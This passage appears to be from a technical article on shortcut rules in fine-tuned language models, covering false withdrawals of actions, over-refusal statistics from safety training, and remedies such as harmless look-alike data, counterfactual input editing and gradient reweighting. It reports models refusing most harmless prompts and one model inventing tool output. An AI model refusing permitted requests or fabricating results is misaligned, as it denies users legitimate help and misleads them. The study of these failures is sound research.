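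Retraining needs a comparison run, because two training runs on the same data can give different models. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a suitable experiment on a harmful behaviour in the open model OLMo 2. It removes the 30,000 most suspect training examples, repeats the preference training and compares the result with a model retrained on the unmodified data. For a rejection rule, a third run that removes the same number of rejections at random would be useful, because removing rejections of any kind might make a model reject less.

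Even if all four tests point to the same cue, they don't show how the rule works inside the model. In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to manage planned actions, such as purchase orders, in a simulated business. Each action depends on conditions, and the model should withdraw the action if they no longer support it. In 34 test cases, one condition failed but a backup still held, so the action should have stood. The model withdrew the action in 26 of those cases.

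The model behaved as if it had learned to withdraw any action that mentions a failed condition. Abouzahra considers this shortcut plausible but cautions that behaviour alone does not identify an internal representation or a learning mechanism. The model might instead ignore the field that lists backups because its fine-tuning data never contained that field, which would produce the same mistakes. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining the model's internals, for example by changing an internal signal, as Brzezinka did with familiarity.

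### Adding the missing cases

Abouzahra's system prompt stated the rule about backups and included a worked example, but the fine-tuned model still broke it. Changing the training data worked much better. Abouzahra built a second training set in which some actions had backups, some permissions depended on other permissions, and more actions needed cutting back because evidence was missing. This set had slightly fewer examples than the first (12,302 versus 12,748), so the improvement did not come from more data.

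The table shows results on scenario types that Abouzahra kept out of training. The last column covers three models trained on the second set with different system prompts.

| Measure | Before this training | Original data | Enriched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the correct decisions | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.88–0.92 |
| Actions with a backup wrongly withdrawn | 0 of 34 | 26 of 34 | 0–1 of 34 |
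| Actions rightly withdrawn when a permission lapsed | 0 of 55 | 13 of 55 | 26–41 of 55 |
| Actions with an independent permission rightly kept | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 6–9 of 18 |
| Actions rightly cut back because of a forbidden combination | 5 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0–3 of 19 |

The original training raised overall agreement by 24 points but introduced 26 false rejections. The starting model had none only because it rarely withdrew anything, missing 182 of 188 necessary withdrawals. The enriched data removed nearly all the false rejections, and the share of scenarios in which the model proposed at least one forbidden action still fell from 63% to 19–31%. Each model took about three and a half hours to train on a single graphics card.

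But the models trained on enriched data were worse at keeping actions that were still permitted after someone revoked a related permission. Their training data included both dependent and independent permissions, so training on examples of both doesn't guarantee that a model learns the distinction. The models may have learned to withdraw actions more readily after any revocation.

The last row shows the opposite error. The policy forbids some combinations of actions, and when one occurs, the model should cut back the later action. Neither training set contained such a combination. Two larger models without this training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, handled 14 and 13 of the 19 cases correctly, while the fine-tuned models usually failed. The model trained on the original data failed in all 19, so the added cases did not cause the problem. None of the four fine-tuned models reported any illegitimate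 messages either, although about 24% of the training steps included such a report. Abouzahra has no explanation for this.

The study has only one training run for each combination of data and system prompt, and the enriched data changed several things at once. A drop from 26 errors to 0 or 1 is still unlikely to be chance, especially as two earlier models trained on the original kind of data made 15 and 16 errors in the same type of case. The starting model also ran in a more compressed form than the fine-tuned ones, so comparisons with the first column are less reliable than comparisons between the other two.

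### Adding harmless look-alikes

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* applied the same idea to refusals. Its 248 harmless rewrites of harmful requests nearly eliminated false refusals of school maths problems but were less effective on other prompts. The table shows results for the Llama 3 model without safeguards, before and after safety training with each set of harmless examples.

| Measure | Before safety training | With about 22,000 Alpaca examples | With 248 look-alikes |
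|---|---|---|---|
| General requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Database questions refused (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench prompts refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Hard harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful SorryBench prompts not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful HEx-PHI prompts not refused | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

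The look-alikes reduced refusals on every harmless set, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless prompts that most resemble harmful ones. With the look-alikes, it also failed to refuse about seven more of every 100 harmful requests on SorryBench.

The examples had to stay close to the originals. With loosely reworded ones, refusals of general requests rose from 21.1% to between 55% and 60%, while the share of harmful SorryBench prompts that got past the model fell to about 4%. A developer can therefore choose between fewer false refusals and slightly stricter safety by varying how closely the harmless examples match. All these figures come from a search for refusal phrases. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* found that this method can be off by several points in either direction, which is too small an error to explain a fall from 99% to 5%.

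Fine-tuning on refusals without any harmless examples can make a model reject nearly everything. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) fine-tuned six models separately on each of five categories of harm, using about 700 refusals per category. The 30 resulting models refused 93–100% of harmful prompts, but also 18.6–99.2% of harmless ones. The paper proposes changing only selected weights instead. In the case where ordinary fine-tuning caused the fewest false refusals, this lowered them from 18.6% to 1.2%, but also lowered refusals of harmful prompts from 99.6% to 91.0%.

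Other remedies have been tested on rejection itself. One is to give reasons without a stock refusal, which worked better than varying the refusal's wording. Another is to balance Tülu 3's false-invention questions with true ones. Kim and Kim's method needs no new prompts, so it is probably the easiest to try first.

### Editing the input

The next two methods have so far only been shown to work on other shortcuts. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the model's weights alone. For each input, an editor writes one version for every value of the suspected cue and keeps the rest the same. The model makes a prediction for each version, and a weighted average gives the final prediction:

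f(x) = Σₛ wₛ M(xₛ)

Here xₛ is the input edited to have cue value s, M(xₛ) is the model's predicted probability for that version, and the weights wₛ add up to 1.

In the office example, an application with strong evidence had a 95% chance of acceptance if it was ordinary and a 37% chance if it was unusual. With equal weights, the average is 66%, so the unusual application is now accepted. Without that evidence, the chances are 40% and 2%, which average 21%, so the unusual application is still rejected.

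Equal weights rank the applications correctly but distort the probabilities. Matton and colleagues assume that, among cases with the same correct outcome, the cue is unrelated to the relevant facts. Each cue value then multiplies the odds by a fixed factor,

P(s | accepted) / P(s | rejected)

In the office's records, 10 of the 210 acceptances and 490 of the 790 rejections were unusual, so being unusual multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 0.077. Removing this factor raises the strong application's chance from 37% to 88%, well above the 66% from equal weights. Matton and colleagues prove that the right weights recover this figure. They can sometimes estimate those weights from the probability the model gives each edited text. Their combined method, Select-CTTA, runs three checks on these estimates and uses equal weights if any check fails.

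They tested it on six models and two tasks. In one task, the model judged whether a maths solution was correct, and the misleading cue was the user's stated opinion. In the other, it decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue was gender. The cue pointed to the right answer about 95% of the time in training, and they reversed the link in the test. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

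| Task and training | Uncorrected | Select-CTTA | Retrained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, trained on the whole text | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths, trained on the answer only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation, trained on the whole text | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, trained on the answer only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

An AUROC of 0.062 means the model almost always ranked the wrong solution higher, so the correction is large. In three of the four cases, the correction worked about as well as retraining on balanced data, or better.

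The method needs a known cue with a short list of possible values. An outdated form or a single trigger word fits, but "looks unusual" has no obvious list of values. Each input also needs two or three predictions instead of one, plus the editing, for which Matton and colleagues used Claude Opus in the occupation task. They averaged probabilities for two labels, so a developer working with written refusals would first have to reduce each answer to a probability of refusing.

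Editing a prompt can also remove information that the model should use. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) studied harmless requests that small open models declined because of one word. Replacing the word most associated with refusal also made the models refuse harmful prompts less often, although the measured harmfulness of their answers rose by at most 0.04. Averaging over edited prompts could weaken a safety rule in the same way, so the developer would need to test this method on harmful requests too.

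### Changing how much each example counts

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, intervene during training. An example's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the model's weights. Their method compares each gradient with the average gradient on a separate validation set in which the shortcut doesn't work. It also measures how much of the push comes from the tokens of the final answer rather than from the reasoning before it. With A for the similarity of the two gradients (from −1 to 1) and R for the answer's share, an example gets the score

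S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

and its weight in the loss is e^(−3S). An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.7 has a score of 0.6, so it counts only about 17% as much as an example with a score of zero. A second step removes parts of the gradient that seem harmful.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a model with 3.2 million parameters, over 2,000 times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on three artificial tasks, with 2,000 examples each. One task was to classify whether two numbers add up to at least 10, but 70% of the training labels followed a simpler rule, whether the first number is at least 5. Averaged over the three tasks, accuracy on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer rose from 19.4% to 87.9%. Training took about 2.5 times as long.

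The comparison somewhat favors the method, because it uses 500 validation examples that all follow the true rule. None of the 11 methods that Cao and colleagues list for comparison adds those examples to the training data, though doing so might also have worked well. To use the method on the office's records, a developer would need a validation set with enough unusual applications that deserved acceptance, and could also train on that set directly.

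A templated rejection contains no reasoning, so all of the gradient comes from the answer and R is 1, whether or not the rejection is justified. That alone would cut the example's weight to 22%. The method would therefore reduce the weight of correct rejections as well as misleading ones, unless the comparison with the validation set distinguished them. Nobody has shown that the comparison does this in a language model of ordinary size.

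### Whether reinforcement learning removes the rule

Most assistants go through further training after supervised fine-tuning, and one might hope that this corrects a bad rule. Tülu 3 makes it possible to check, because its developers released the model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. Murray and colleagues followed three learned habits through these stages in the 8-billion-parameter version:

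- giving short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian
- giving code without an introduction when a prompt contains "Write a Python function"
- using a particular format for maths solutions when the question has a long, elaborate introduction

Murray and colleagues measured each habit by adding its trigger to a set of prompts and comparing the answers with those to the original prompts. The habits grew stronger at some stages and weaker at others, in no pattern the researchers could predict, but none disappeared.

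None of the three habits is a rejection. The false denials of true inventions and the refusals about the iPhone 13 occurred in the finished model, so the later stages had not removed them. Their strength before those stages is unknown, and the retraining experiments on inventions did not include a full round of reinforcement learning.

A fourth habit shows that a model can keep a rule that lowers its reward. Many of Tülu 3's maths examples contain LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and use a Python tool that the model can't run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other maths questions, the model used this tool 50% more often, sometimes invented its output, and got more answers wrong. The habit remained after reinforcement learning on maths, where wrong answers earn no reward.

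Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already produces occasionally. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that a behaviour with a negligible initial probability is hard to discover and reinforce. Suppose training samples 16 answers to a harmless prompt. If the model helps 20% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one answer is helpful. If it helps once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is 1.6%, and training will rarely have a helpful answer to reward. A stock opening with a probability above 99%, like those Kim and Kim measured for harmful requests, would create this problem if it also appeared on harmless prompts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* found that a correct reward can still teach a new behaviour if it gives enough feedback along the way.

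The weakness may appear only in rare cases. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) studies this by removing many high-risk cases from a medical model's fine-tuning data, and the model still performs well overall. The first check is whether such a model still sometimes answers those high-risk cases correctly.

Reinforcement learning can also teach false refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* trained the unprotected Llama model with a reward for avoiding harmful answers, using Alpaca for the harmless examples. The model then refused only 6.7% of general requests and none of the maths problems, far fewer than after supervised training, but it refused 98.5% of the hard harmless prompts in OR-Bench. Replacing Alpaca with the 248 look-alikes lowered this to 57.1%. However, the share of harmful SorryBench prompts that the model failed to refuse rose from 8.2% to 25.3%,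 a larger loss of safety than before.

More supervised training may be a better way to change a refusal habit. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) altered models to refuse less and then trained them further. Supervised training on general data largely restored the refusals, even though only about 0.1% of the answers in that data were refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback left the alteration in place, although its reward model gave harmful answers low scores. The supervised training ran for 1,024 steps and the reinforcement learning for about 420, which could explain part of the difference. Because the experiment restored refusals rather than removing false ones, a developer would still need to repeat the matched-pair tests after each stage of training.
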